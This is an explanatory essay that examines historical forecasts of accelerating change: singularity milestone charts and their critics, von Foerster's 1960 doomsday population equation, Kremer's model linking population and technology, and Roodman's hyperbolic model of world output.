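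Not every list gives this line. If milestones came once a century, every gap would be 100 years and the line would be flat. The charts show that the events people choose are much denser near the present, but they can't show whether important events really became more frequent or people just divide the recent past more finely.

### Kelly's and Schmidhuber's objections

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a version of this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006. He argued that the chart would put the singularity at "now" whenever someone drew it, so if Benjamin Franklin had made one in 1800, it would have put the singularity at 1800.

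Kelly's claim that every log-log graph behaves this way is too strong, since a graph of evenly spaced events would not. Franklin's result would also have depended on which events he chose. If he had applied Korotayev's formula, in which the time left is about 2.05 times the current gap, to Modis's list up to 1775, the gap between classical Greece and the invention of zero would have given an end date around 1610. The next gap would have given 2410, and the one after that 2110. Franklin would have needed a list with more eighteenth-century events for the chart to point to 1800, and someone in 1800 would probably have made such a list.

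The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explains why in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He starts with his own list, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. He places a major development at 512 lifetimes (modern humans spreading out from Africa), 256 (the bow and arrow), 128 (farming), 64 (writing) and so on down to half a lifetime (personal computers and the web). He estimates that the dates are accurate to within about 10 per cent.

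Schmidhuber then gives reasons to distrust the list. He was born in 1963 and wants to live to see the end point, so he may have noticed the patterns that suited him. A historian in 1525 could have found a similar pattern. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps had kept halving, the dates would have converged on about 1540.

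Schmidhuber suggests that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. History books would then give about as much space to the period from two to four lifetimes ago as to the period from one to two lifetimes ago. Milestones drawn from those books would be spread evenly over logarithmic time and would produce the straight line even if nothing had accelerated. He raised the question again in an update (Schmidhuber, 2012) but did not settle it.

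These objections apply to the charts, not to every idea of a technological singularity. In a reply under a 2026 repost of Kelly's essay, someone who appears to be Kelly agrees with a reader that a sudden change in kind could come "any day now".

### Whether two independent lists answer the objection

Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both lists, including how Modis and Panov had selected and dated events. He changed his mind when the fits turned out so similar, because the two had not used a single source in common. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists or in Russian translation. The lists also share few milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, a period for which Modis has ten and Panov has seven.

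This rules out copying and makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one author's taste. But it doesn't answer Schmidhuber's objection. Modis and Panov were both looking back from around 2000, and each wanted a few dozen events at most to cover billions of years. If people generally remember the recent past in more detail, their sources would share that bias whatever language they were in. The differences between the lists arguably weaken Korotayev's case. If two very different sets of events give nearly the same line, the line may depend more on how people space out milestones than on what happened.

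The agreement between 2027 and 2029 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the last few entries largely determine the end date, and both lists have an entry in 1950 followed by one in the 1990s.

A better test would be to compare lists from different centuries. They should all point to about the same date if the acceleration is real, but to later dates for later compilers if it comes from memory. There is little evidence of this kind, but Korotayev mentions a 1909 calculation by the American historian Henry Adams, which gave two answers, 1921 and 2025. The first fits the memory explanation, and the second is close to Korotayev's own date.

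Modis wrote in 2012 that fading memory would be enough to explain the pattern in his milestones. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he replies that milestones of the highest importance probably survive in memory, and that his forecasts depend mostly on events since the Renaissance, too recent for anything that important to be forgotten. But the historian of 1525 was also relying on recent and important events. The bias could come from including too many recent milestones as well as from forgetting old ones.

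Korotayev also argues that world population followed an equation of the same form until the early 1970s. Population figures are better evidence of acceleration because they don't depend on which events people remember. But they only measure population, and don't show that the milestones were well chosen.

### A possible mechanism

Bellina and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2024, propose a reason to expect a hyperbola based on the theory of the adjacent possible. In this theory, new things come from combining things that already exist. Three elements can form seven combinations, counting single elements. Ten can form 1,023, and twenty more than a million.

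Let M be the number of milestones so far. The model gives each combination of i elements a weight of αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1, so large combinations count for less. Adding them all up gives

dM/dt = ν[(1 + α)^M − 1] ≈ ν·e^(βM), with β = ln(1 + α),

where ν sets the time scale. If y is the rate dM/dt, then dy/dt = βy², and the solution is

y = 1 / [β(S − t)],

where S is the end date. This is Korotayev's formula again, with 1/β as the constant. The fitted values of β are 0.513 for Modis's list and 0.608 for Panov's, so the constants are about 1.95 and 1.64.

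Many inventions plausibly came from combining existing technologies, but on these lists the model also treats the formation of the Milky Way and the origin of orangutans as ingredients that can be combined with the printing press. Bellina and colleagues say they allow every combination because they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions. The model's good fit is weak evidence for it, because any list spread evenly over logarithmic time would fit about as well.

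Their equation reaches infinity at S only if time is continuous. When the model moves in steps from one milestone to the next, the rate is always finite and the milestones continue past S. They therefore see no basis for treating S as the date of either a great transition or a slowdown. The model contains no limits on resources or anything else that could slow growth, so it can't predict when such limits will matter.

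### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. According to Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), where the blogger Kevin Drum discussed Kurzweil's book, the forecast depends mainly on computing power. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain about 20 years later, and machines would then design better machines. He didn't get his dates by extending the milestone line, so the match between his 2029 and Korotayev's seems to be a coincidence.

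Drum agreed with Kurzweil about AI but not about the chart, which stopped about 30 years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now arrive about a week apart. This roughly matches the derivation above. If each gap is about half the age of the event before it, an event from a month ago should have been followed by another two weeks later.

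Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot isn't valid. The chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past, and its time axis can't continue into the future. He wrote that forecasters should plot the trend against ordinary time and check that nothing will make it level off.

He is right that the time axis measures years before the present and so can't show future dates. But this means that the "Countdown to Singularity" can't show when a singularity would happen. His suggested alternative doesn't help with this data, because Korotayev plotted the milestones against ordinary time and found a hyperbola, not the exponential Kurzweil had in mind. The case for 2029 and 2045 therefore has to rest on the evidence about computers and AI.

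### The S-curve reading

Modis drew almost the opposite conclusion from his list. He thinks that change is now near its fastest and will soon slow down.

He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes all milestones are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is a constant divided by the gap that follows it. This is the same number as Korotayev's rate, and the two men disagree only about which curve to fit to it.

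Modis uses a logistic curve, or S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If total complexity follows an S-curve, the amount added by each milestone follows a bell-shaped curve:

added complexity = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀)))(1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))].

Here n is the milestone's number in the list, M is the ceiling, and n₀ is the position of the peak. This α is unrelated to the one in the combinatorial model. Long before the peak, the added complexity grows by a factor of e^α per milestone. In Modis's 2025 version, which covers 14 milestones from fire to AI, α is about 0.8 and the factor is about 2.2. The gaps therefore shrink at about the same rate as in the straight-line version. The curve peaks at n₀ = 13.7, between the internet (milestone 13) and AI (milestone 14).

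He expects a peak because of an analogy with physics. Coffee and cream are easy to describe before they mix and after they have mixed completely, but are most complex in between, when there are swirls. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, argues that history has followed a similar path, with complexity highest when disorder is growing fastest. The analogy is weak because human society, unlike a cup of coffee left alone, constantly takes in energy and doesn't have to move towards uniformity on any timescale relevant to a forecast.

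The data don't give much support for a peak either. Before the Renaissance, the bell curve and the straight-line version are almost identical. In his 2012 chapter, Modis described the bell curve's slightly better fit and the position of its last data point as "weak arguments". That point, the 45-year gap from 1950 to 1995, was only slightly shorter than the 50-year gap before it. He also took the curve's symmetry to imply that the universe will end in about 15 billion years, which suggests that he was drawing stronger conclusions than 28 milestones can support.

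Korotayev also expects a slowdown, and thinks it began a few decades before his end date of 2029. He bases this on population, which stopped following its own hyperbola in the early 1970s, and on evidence that economic and technological growth has slowed in recent decades. The slowdown isn't part of his formula, in which the rate rises without limit until 2029.

### How the forecasts have done

Modis's 2002 study extended the list in two ways. If the gaps kept shrinking by a constant factor, the next five milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and the series would end in about 2022. Modis calls this version exponential because complexity grows by a fixed factor per milestone, but plotted against calendar time it is a hyperbola. If the series instead followed an S-curve, the next milestones would come in 2033 and 2078.

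| Forecast | Next milestone after 1995 | End date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's list, gaps shrinking by a constant factor | 2009 | about 2022 | wrong: Modis found none of the five milestones, and the end date has passed |
| Korotayev's formula, if extended | about 2012 | 2029 | about 11 years too early, if Modis is right that the next one was in 2023 |
| Bellina and colleagues' stepwise model | 2045, or 2025 with Modis's original dates | none | close, with the corrected dates |
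| Modis's S-curve of 2002 | 2033 | none | ten years too late, by his own count |
| Modis's S-curve of 2025 | 2050 to 2052, counting from AI in 2023 | none | too early to judge |
| Kurzweil | human-level AI by 2029 | singularity in 2045 | too early to judge |

The clearest result is that the constant-factor version failed. Modis's 2020 update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reported that the first three milestones predicted by that version had not appeared. It suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. His next paper reported that all five milestones were missing.

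In 2025 Modis decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, comparable to the internet. He presents this as support for the S-curve because he had suggested AI as the next milestone, but it came 28 years after the internet instead of the 38 he had forecast. In his latest list, the last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The most recent gap is the shortest so far, and the slowdown appears only in the forecast part of the curve.

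The score also depends on Modis's judgement, because he decides what counts as a milestone. A friend once urged him to include Facebook, which would have changed the forecasts' score. His 2026 list combines social media, big data and AI into a single milestone dated 2023. Splitting them up would shorten the gaps between milestones and make change appear to be speeding up.

Some of Modis's other forecasts are easier to check because they used S-curves fitted to measured quantities. In 2012 he wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of Americans and would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union. He expected it to level off at 33 per cent in the rest of the world within about ten years, and to grow further only after a long pause. Internet use has since gone well past all three levels. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise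 less than eightfold before reaching a limit, but the largest processors now far exceed that limit. Growth was likely to level off eventually in both cases, but the fitted curves put the ceilings much too low.

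## The population equation of 1960 and the theory behind it

Another way to forecast from the past is to use population instead of milestones. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted an equation to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. The equation gives an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. It described world population fairly well until the 1990s and then failed badly. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a theory of why population had grown this way, which also explains why that pattern ended.

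### Twenty-four estimates and an end date

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then have to compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people might be different because they communicate. They can form coalitions and face nature almost as a single player, and a bigger coalition may be better at keeping its members alive. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) similarly contrasts people with bacteria, which can multiply but can't think.

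They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1/k) · N.

This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the end date. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left 1958 out of the calculation. They then used least squares, a method that picks the curve with the smallest total squared error. The result was

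N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the date at which the equation gives an infinite population.

The stated error in the end date was 5.5 years either way, giving a range of mid-2021 to mid-2032. This error measures how precisely the data fix the date if the equation is right, and leaves out the possibility that the equation will stop applying. Von Foerster and colleagues were reassured that they had to extend the record by only 4 per cent of the time since Christ, but over those few decades the population had to go from about 3 billion to infinity.

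They also argued that the equation would have worked in the past. Using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This kind of test, which milestone lists lack, counts in the equation's favour, although no ruler before modern times had a reliable estimate of world population.

The formula fit well partly because of which population estimates the 1960 paper used. Kremer's estimates, most of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, put the population at 170 million in the year 1, while the formula gives 95 million. For 10,000 BCE, Kremer's estimate is 4 million and the formula gives 16 million.

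### How seriously they meant it

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November. Von Foerster chose the 13th because it was a Friday, and it was also his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date was a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) had already reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

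For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers to find out what he had intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he kept up the act. In an early version, humanity choked to death on the chosen day, which he and his co-authors changed to "squeezed to death". When *Science* forwarded a letter about the paper, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise at the last minute when he learned that the letter was also a joke.

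The three engineers meant their warning more seriously than the date. Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and the paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. It would have to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, which the engineers expected to be extraordinarily difficult. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that he wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

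The forecast annoyed demographers. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reproduces part of a retrospective from *Science*, gives one of their objections, that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This rules out an infinite population but barely affects the rest of the forecast, because under the formula the doubling time falls to nine months only about 18 months before the end date, when there would already be 120 billion people. Another critic, the public health expert Harold Dorn, predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, but it held up for about three decades.

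### When the formula failed

A common simplification rounds the exponent to 1 and the end date to 2027:

population in millions = 215,000 / (2027 − t).

For 1970, for example, this is 215,000 / 57, or about 3,770 million. The table compares both versions with the estimated population.

| Year | Simplified formula (millions) | Original formula (millions) | Actual population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
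| 1900 | 1,690 | 1,480 | 1,625 |
| 1970 | 3,770 | 3,280 | 3,690 |
| 1990 | 5,810 | 5,030 | 5,330 |
| 2000 | 7,960 | 6,880 | about 6,170 |
| 2020 | 30,700 | 26,600 | about 7,890 |

The simplified formula overestimated the world's population by 2 per cent in 1970, 9 per cent in 1990 and 29 per cent in 2000. By 2020 it gave almost four times the real population. In October 2026, a month before the formula's end date, the population was about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

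Writers disagree about when the equation began to fail, partly because the simplified version gives figures about 15 per cent higher than the original. The real population was ahead of the original's forecast for decades. Stuart Umpleby's list of papers on the equation includes one from 1987 titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the end date. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to falter around 1993, while *End of the world in 2026?* puts the escape from doomsday at around 2000.

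Growth rates show the break much earlier. In the 1960s the original formula implied average growth of 1.6 per cent a year, and the population grew at 2.0 per cent. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9 per cent. In the 1980s the formula implied 2.4 per cent, but actual growth had slipped to 1.8 per cent. Because the population had grown faster than the formula implied in the 1960s, the formula's total did not catch up until the mid-1990s. The forecast would therefore have looked good to anyone checking only the total for about 20 years after the growth rate had stopped rising.

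### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that a larger population would grow faster, but they had no economic model to explain why. Kremer derived the same result from assumptions about farming, family size and invention.

He started with output, Y, which depends on the level of technology, A, and the number of people, p:

Y = A · p^α, with α between 0 and 1.

The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore

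y = Y / p = A / p^(1−α),

which rises when technology improves and falls when the population grows.

The next assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When income is above some level ȳ, more children survive and the population grows. When income is below ȳ, the population shrinks. This level is often called subsistence, though in Kremer's model it doesn't have to be the bare minimum for survival and can differ between countries. If the population adjusts quickly, income always returns to ȳ, and

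p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

Population then depends only on technology. If α = 2/3, population is proportional to the cube of A, so a 10 per cent improvement in technology supports 33 per cent more people at the same income per person.

Finally, Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas. If g is the average contribution per person, then

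growth rate of technology = g · p.

According to the equation for p, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Combining the two gives

growth rate of population = [g / (1−α)] · p.

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. It describes a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas support more people.

Because land is fixed, a given technology can support only a limited number of people at income ȳ. Under Malthus's assumption, better technology increases the population instead of making the same number of people richer. The acceleration comes from the assumption about invention, which relies on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another from using it. An invention takes the same effort to make whether a thousand people benefit or a million. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless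 of population, the other two assumptions would give only exponential growth.

In the model, the relevant population is everyone whose ideas can eventually reach a place. For most of the Old World, that included people across a very large area, even if ideas took centuries to cross it. The model therefore does not imply that countries with more people should be richer. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use technology from all over the world.

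### If ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. The economist Charles Jones had argued in 1992 that this was arbitrary, and Kremer adopted his more general version:

dA/dt = g · p · A^φ, so that the growth rate of technology = g · p / A^(1−φ).

If φ is 1, this is the original model. If φ is less than 1, ideas get harder to find, meaning each percentage improvement takes more people than the last.

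As long as Malthus's assumption holds, this has surprisingly little effect on population. Replacing A with its value in terms of p gives

growth rate of population ∝ p^(1 − (1−α)(1−φ)).

If α is 2/3 and φ is 0, the exponent is 2/3, so doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by about 1.6 instead of 2. Growth is still hyperbolic and has an end date, because the number of people looking for ideas rises fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. With this α, φ would have to be −2 or lower to remove the end date.

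The effect is much larger if better technology no longer leads to more people. If population grows at a fixed rate n regardless of technology, and φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology settles at n / (1−φ). For example, if n is 1 per cent a year and φ is 0.5, technology improves by 2 per cent a year, which is exponential growth that never becomes infinite at a finite date. If the population stops growing, technology continues to improve, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The same difficulty in finding ideas can therefore lead to an explosion, steady growth or a gradual slowdown, depending on how population changes.

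Kremer also considered whether technology might have accelerated independently of population. That would require a φ of about 4 to match the historical record. But technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which with a φ of 4 should have made its growth rate eight times as high, and no increase close to that occurred. He concluded that φ can't be above 1 in the modern period, and thought it implausible that it had been much higher in the past.

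He roughly estimated φ by requiring the model to fit both the past and the present. For the past, population growth had to be proportional to population. For the present, he assumed that technology was improving by 2 per cent a year and population was growing by 1 per cent a year in the economies doing the research. This gave a φ of 0.4, with total research output rising slightly faster than the number of people. The calculation has as many unknowns as equations, so the model would have fitted these numbers whether or not it was right.

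### Growth rates since one million BCE

Kremer's first test compared population size with how fast the population grew next. He divided the time from one million BCE to 1990 into 37 periods, the longest lasting 700,000 years and the shortest ten, though his population figures for the early periods are very rough. He then fitted a straight line to growth rate against population. The line should slope upwards and pass close to zero growth at zero population if the model is right, and be flat if technology improved independently of population.

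The line sloped upwards and passed almost exactly through zero. Each extra billion people went with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth (standard error 0.03). The simplified formula has a similar slope, since dividing the population by 215,000 million gives 0.47 percentage points per billion.

The pattern held when Kremer used different data. Starting in 200 BCE gave a slope of 0.54. Three other historical series, with between 5 and 18 periods each, gave slopes from 0.50 to 0.82. When he used only evenly spaced periods of about 200 years, the slope rose to 1.11. He had expected an increase, because growth speeds up within such long periods.

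The line accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, but this mostly reflects the last two centuries, when both population and growth were far higher than before. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer periods, the share fell to 62 per cent. The earlier figures fit the model only loosely. Population averaged about 20 million between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and grew by 0.037 per cent a year. Between 1 and 1600 it averaged about 270 million, about 13 times as many, but growth only doubled, to 0.073 per cent. Kremer found signs of a break around 200 BCE and suggested that people settling new land might have raised the earlier growth rates. Disasters also held back growth in the later period. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the Mongol conquests.

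Kremer acknowledged that an exponential function of the date, with the right constant, could replace population in the calculation. Growth clearly sped up over the long run, but a single history of the world can't show that population was the cause.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

For that reason, Kremer's second test compared separate populations. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island (a small island near Tasmania) then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

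The last column of the table gives the density that Kremer's simple model predicts for 1500. He set the model's one free constant to match Eurasia and Africa, and started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
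| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | none given |

Kremer ranked the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. Eurasia and Africa together came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australia was third, and its people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania was fourth. Its people lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had stopped making bone tools their ancestors used. Flinders Island was last, and its people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that still had people, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

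These odds assume that the regions differ only in size. A larger landmass also tends to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors didn't matter. The simple model also can't explain Tasmania's losses, because technology in it never declines. Kremer suggested adding a rate at which people forget techniques, so that a very small population could lose them faster than it replaced them.

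The model predicts the ranking better than it predicts the numbers. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. To match Eurasia and Africa, it also needs a feedback about six times as strong as in the first test. With feedback that strong, the population of Eurasia and Africa would have been growing by 1.4 per cent a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity around 1573. Kremer pointed out that a larger starting population, and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, would raise the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2. The comparison is reasonable evidence that isolation and small populations slow technology down, but we can't infer from it how strong the feedback was.

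### The demographic transition

In Kremer's simple model, population immediately reaches whatever level technology can support. His fuller version limits how fast it can grow. As incomes rise from a low level, population grows faster because fewer people die. Growth peaks at some intermediate income, then slows as people get richer and have fewer children.

This is enough to end the acceleration. As the population rises, technology improves faster, until population can't keep up even at its maximum growth rate. Income per person then rises, and once it passes the level at which population grows fastest, population growth falls. With the slope from Kremer's first test, a world of 4 billion people would need to grow by 2.1 per cent a year. The world reached 4 billion in the mid-1970s, and growth had already peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in the late 1960s.

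As societies grow richer, families become smaller, a shift demographers call the demographic transition. Death rates usually fall first, thanks to better food, sanitation and medicine, and the population grows unusually fast until birth rates fall too. Economists have several explanations for the fall in births. One is that when wages rise, particularly women's, parents give up more income by spending time raising children. Another is that parents spend more on educating each child.

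The 1960 paper appeared during this delay, when death rates had fallen quickly in much of the world and birth rates were still high. By then Malthus's assumption had failed in the richer countries. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year over the nineteenth century, which could not have happened if population growth had absorbed every improvement in technology. World population probably stayed close to the hyperbola until the 1970s because medicine and sanitation were spreading, not because the original feedback was working as before.

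In *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, published in *Science* in October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall calls the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances" (quoted by Slashdot). That describes the mid-twentieth century well, but it is less fair to the equation as a summary of earlier history, when technology and population had been linked for thousands of years.

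Cohen objected in his interview with Gibbs that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, though the paper did discuss smaller families as a policy goal. In November 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant in middle age, read about the paper in a magazine and wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon end if women could have only the children they wanted. MacEachern found the letter in the archive, along with von Foerster's reply agreeing with everything she had said. By 2026 humanity was probably having too few children to replace itself, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). Fertility had fallen without the need for a worldwide peoplo-stat. The population is still growing because past growth has left so many people of childbearing age.

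This change would have been hard to detect from population totals alone. When Kremer tested for a break in 1970, using data up to 1990, he found little evidence of one with his preferred method, even though growth had been slowing for two decades. The change was much clearer in birth rates, which showed that rising incomes were no longer producing larger families. Forecasts from models that apply the feedback loop to economic output, such as David Roodman's model of the world economy since 10,000 BCE, similarly depend on whether extra output still leads to more people, or to anything else that can produce new ideas.

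## Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

World population growth has fallen by about half since the late 1960s, but growth in gross world product has slowed much less. The accelerating trend might therefore still hold for output, though it has ended for population. Roodman (2020) tested this in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, using estimates of output covering 12,000 years. His preferred model reaches infinite output in about 2047.

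David Roodman did this work for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to check the common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. Psychologists have found that forecasts improve when people consider how similar cases turned out as well as the details of the case at hand. So Roodman looked at economic history to see how often growth had changed and by how much.

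Roodman explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, that he modeled output because he thinks it is a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate. Output can pay for research, machines and schooling as well as children, whereas in an equation for population alone, people are the only source of more people. When he fitted the same model to population, the median projected date for population to become infinite was 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. He thinks the fall in fertility explains why this date is later than the one for output.

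### How he built the series

GWP is the number of people multiplied by average output per person. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied 4 million people by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. All amounts are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | GWP (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
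| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78.4 |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 |

Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, population grew 260-fold while output per person less than doubled. The early part of the output series therefore mostly reflects population growth, and it uses the same atlas of population history as Kremer's series.

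Maddison estimated output per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that output per person rose and fell with population. This is probably wrong for the Black Death. His figure falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, but historians think average income in Europe rose over that period. He also rejected DeLong's adjustment for new and better products, which added a fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to DeLong's earlier series for gross world product. Products had improved before 1800 too, and Roodman had no way to measure by how much.

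Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are especially speculative. He also thought the development of language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, might have changed how ideas spread.

### The growth equation and the time to infinity

Leaving out randomness and a very small rate of loss, the model is

g = s · Y^B,

where g is the growth rate, Y is GWP, and s is a constant. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

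We can work out the time to infinity from g and B alone. A 1 per cent rise in output raises the growth rate by about B per cent. Since output grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate B · g:

dg/dt = B · g².

It follows that

d(1/g)/dt = −(1/g²) · dg/dt = −B.

So 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year. It reaches zero after

1 / (B · g) years,

and at that moment both the growth rate and output are infinite. This happens for any B above zero, though a small B can put the date centuries away.

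The world economy grew by about 3 per cent in 2019. Starting from that rate, with B at 0.55, output would reach infinity in 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. That would be 2080, much later than Roodman's 2047. For output to reach infinity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, growth in 2019 would have to have been 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent.

This arithmetic leaves out the model's random shocks, but including them makes little difference. Roodman's fitted values of s and B give output growth of 7.1 per cent in 2019 and, without the shocks, infinite output in about 2044. With the shocks included, the median date is 2047.

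The gap between 3 and 6.5 per cent arises because the equation calculates growth only from the level of output, not from its recent growth rate. The table below compares the equation's growth rate at the start of each period with the average rate that followed. Both rates are continuously compounded.

| Period | Equation's rate at the start | Actual average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
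| 1000–1500 | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.33% | 0.31% |
| 1820–1913 | 0.56% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

During industrialisation and after the Second World War, world output grew much faster than the equation predicts. Output reached a level at which the equation predicts very fast growth, but actual growth stayed at about 3.5 per cent.

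### How the model includes chance

Wars, plagues and inventions push output above or below any smooth curve. Kremer predicted growth in each period from the population at its start and treated the difference from actual growth as an error. Roodman objected that this didn't account for how a shock early in a period affects growth in the rest of it.

In Roodman's model, chance acts all the time. In each tiny step, output changes by the amount the growth equation gives, plus a random amount that can be positive or negative, and the next step starts from the new level. A plague therefore lowers output immediately and also slows later growth, while an early invention does the opposite. The full equation is

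dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ · Y^(1+B/2) dW,

where dW is the random push and σ sets its typical size. The δ term allows for a constant rate of loss, which turned out to be only about 0.003 per cent a year. Roodman adapted the equation from models used in finance.

Each run of this equation gives a different alternative history. Roodman plotted 20 of them, all starting from the real figure for 10,000 BCE. Output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one run, and in some it had not done so by 5000 CE.

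Together, such runs give a probability for every level of output at every date. Roodman could therefore look for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the real figures most probable, estimate the uncertainty in those values, and check whether output in a given year was unusually high or low. The method also works with uneven gaps in the data, which range from 5,000 years at the start to nine years at the end.

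Roodman tested the method on artificial histories where he already knew B. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. His own model generated those histories, so his method was bound to do well.

The formula for the random pushes is less convincing. Roodman chose it because it made the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that it may misrepresent the role of chance in economic history. With his fitted values, the pushes in 2019 have a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of output a year. In his data, yearly growth from 1951 to 2019 stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 per cent. The model allows for much larger swings than the modern economy has had, so a long period of slow growth counts against it less than it should.

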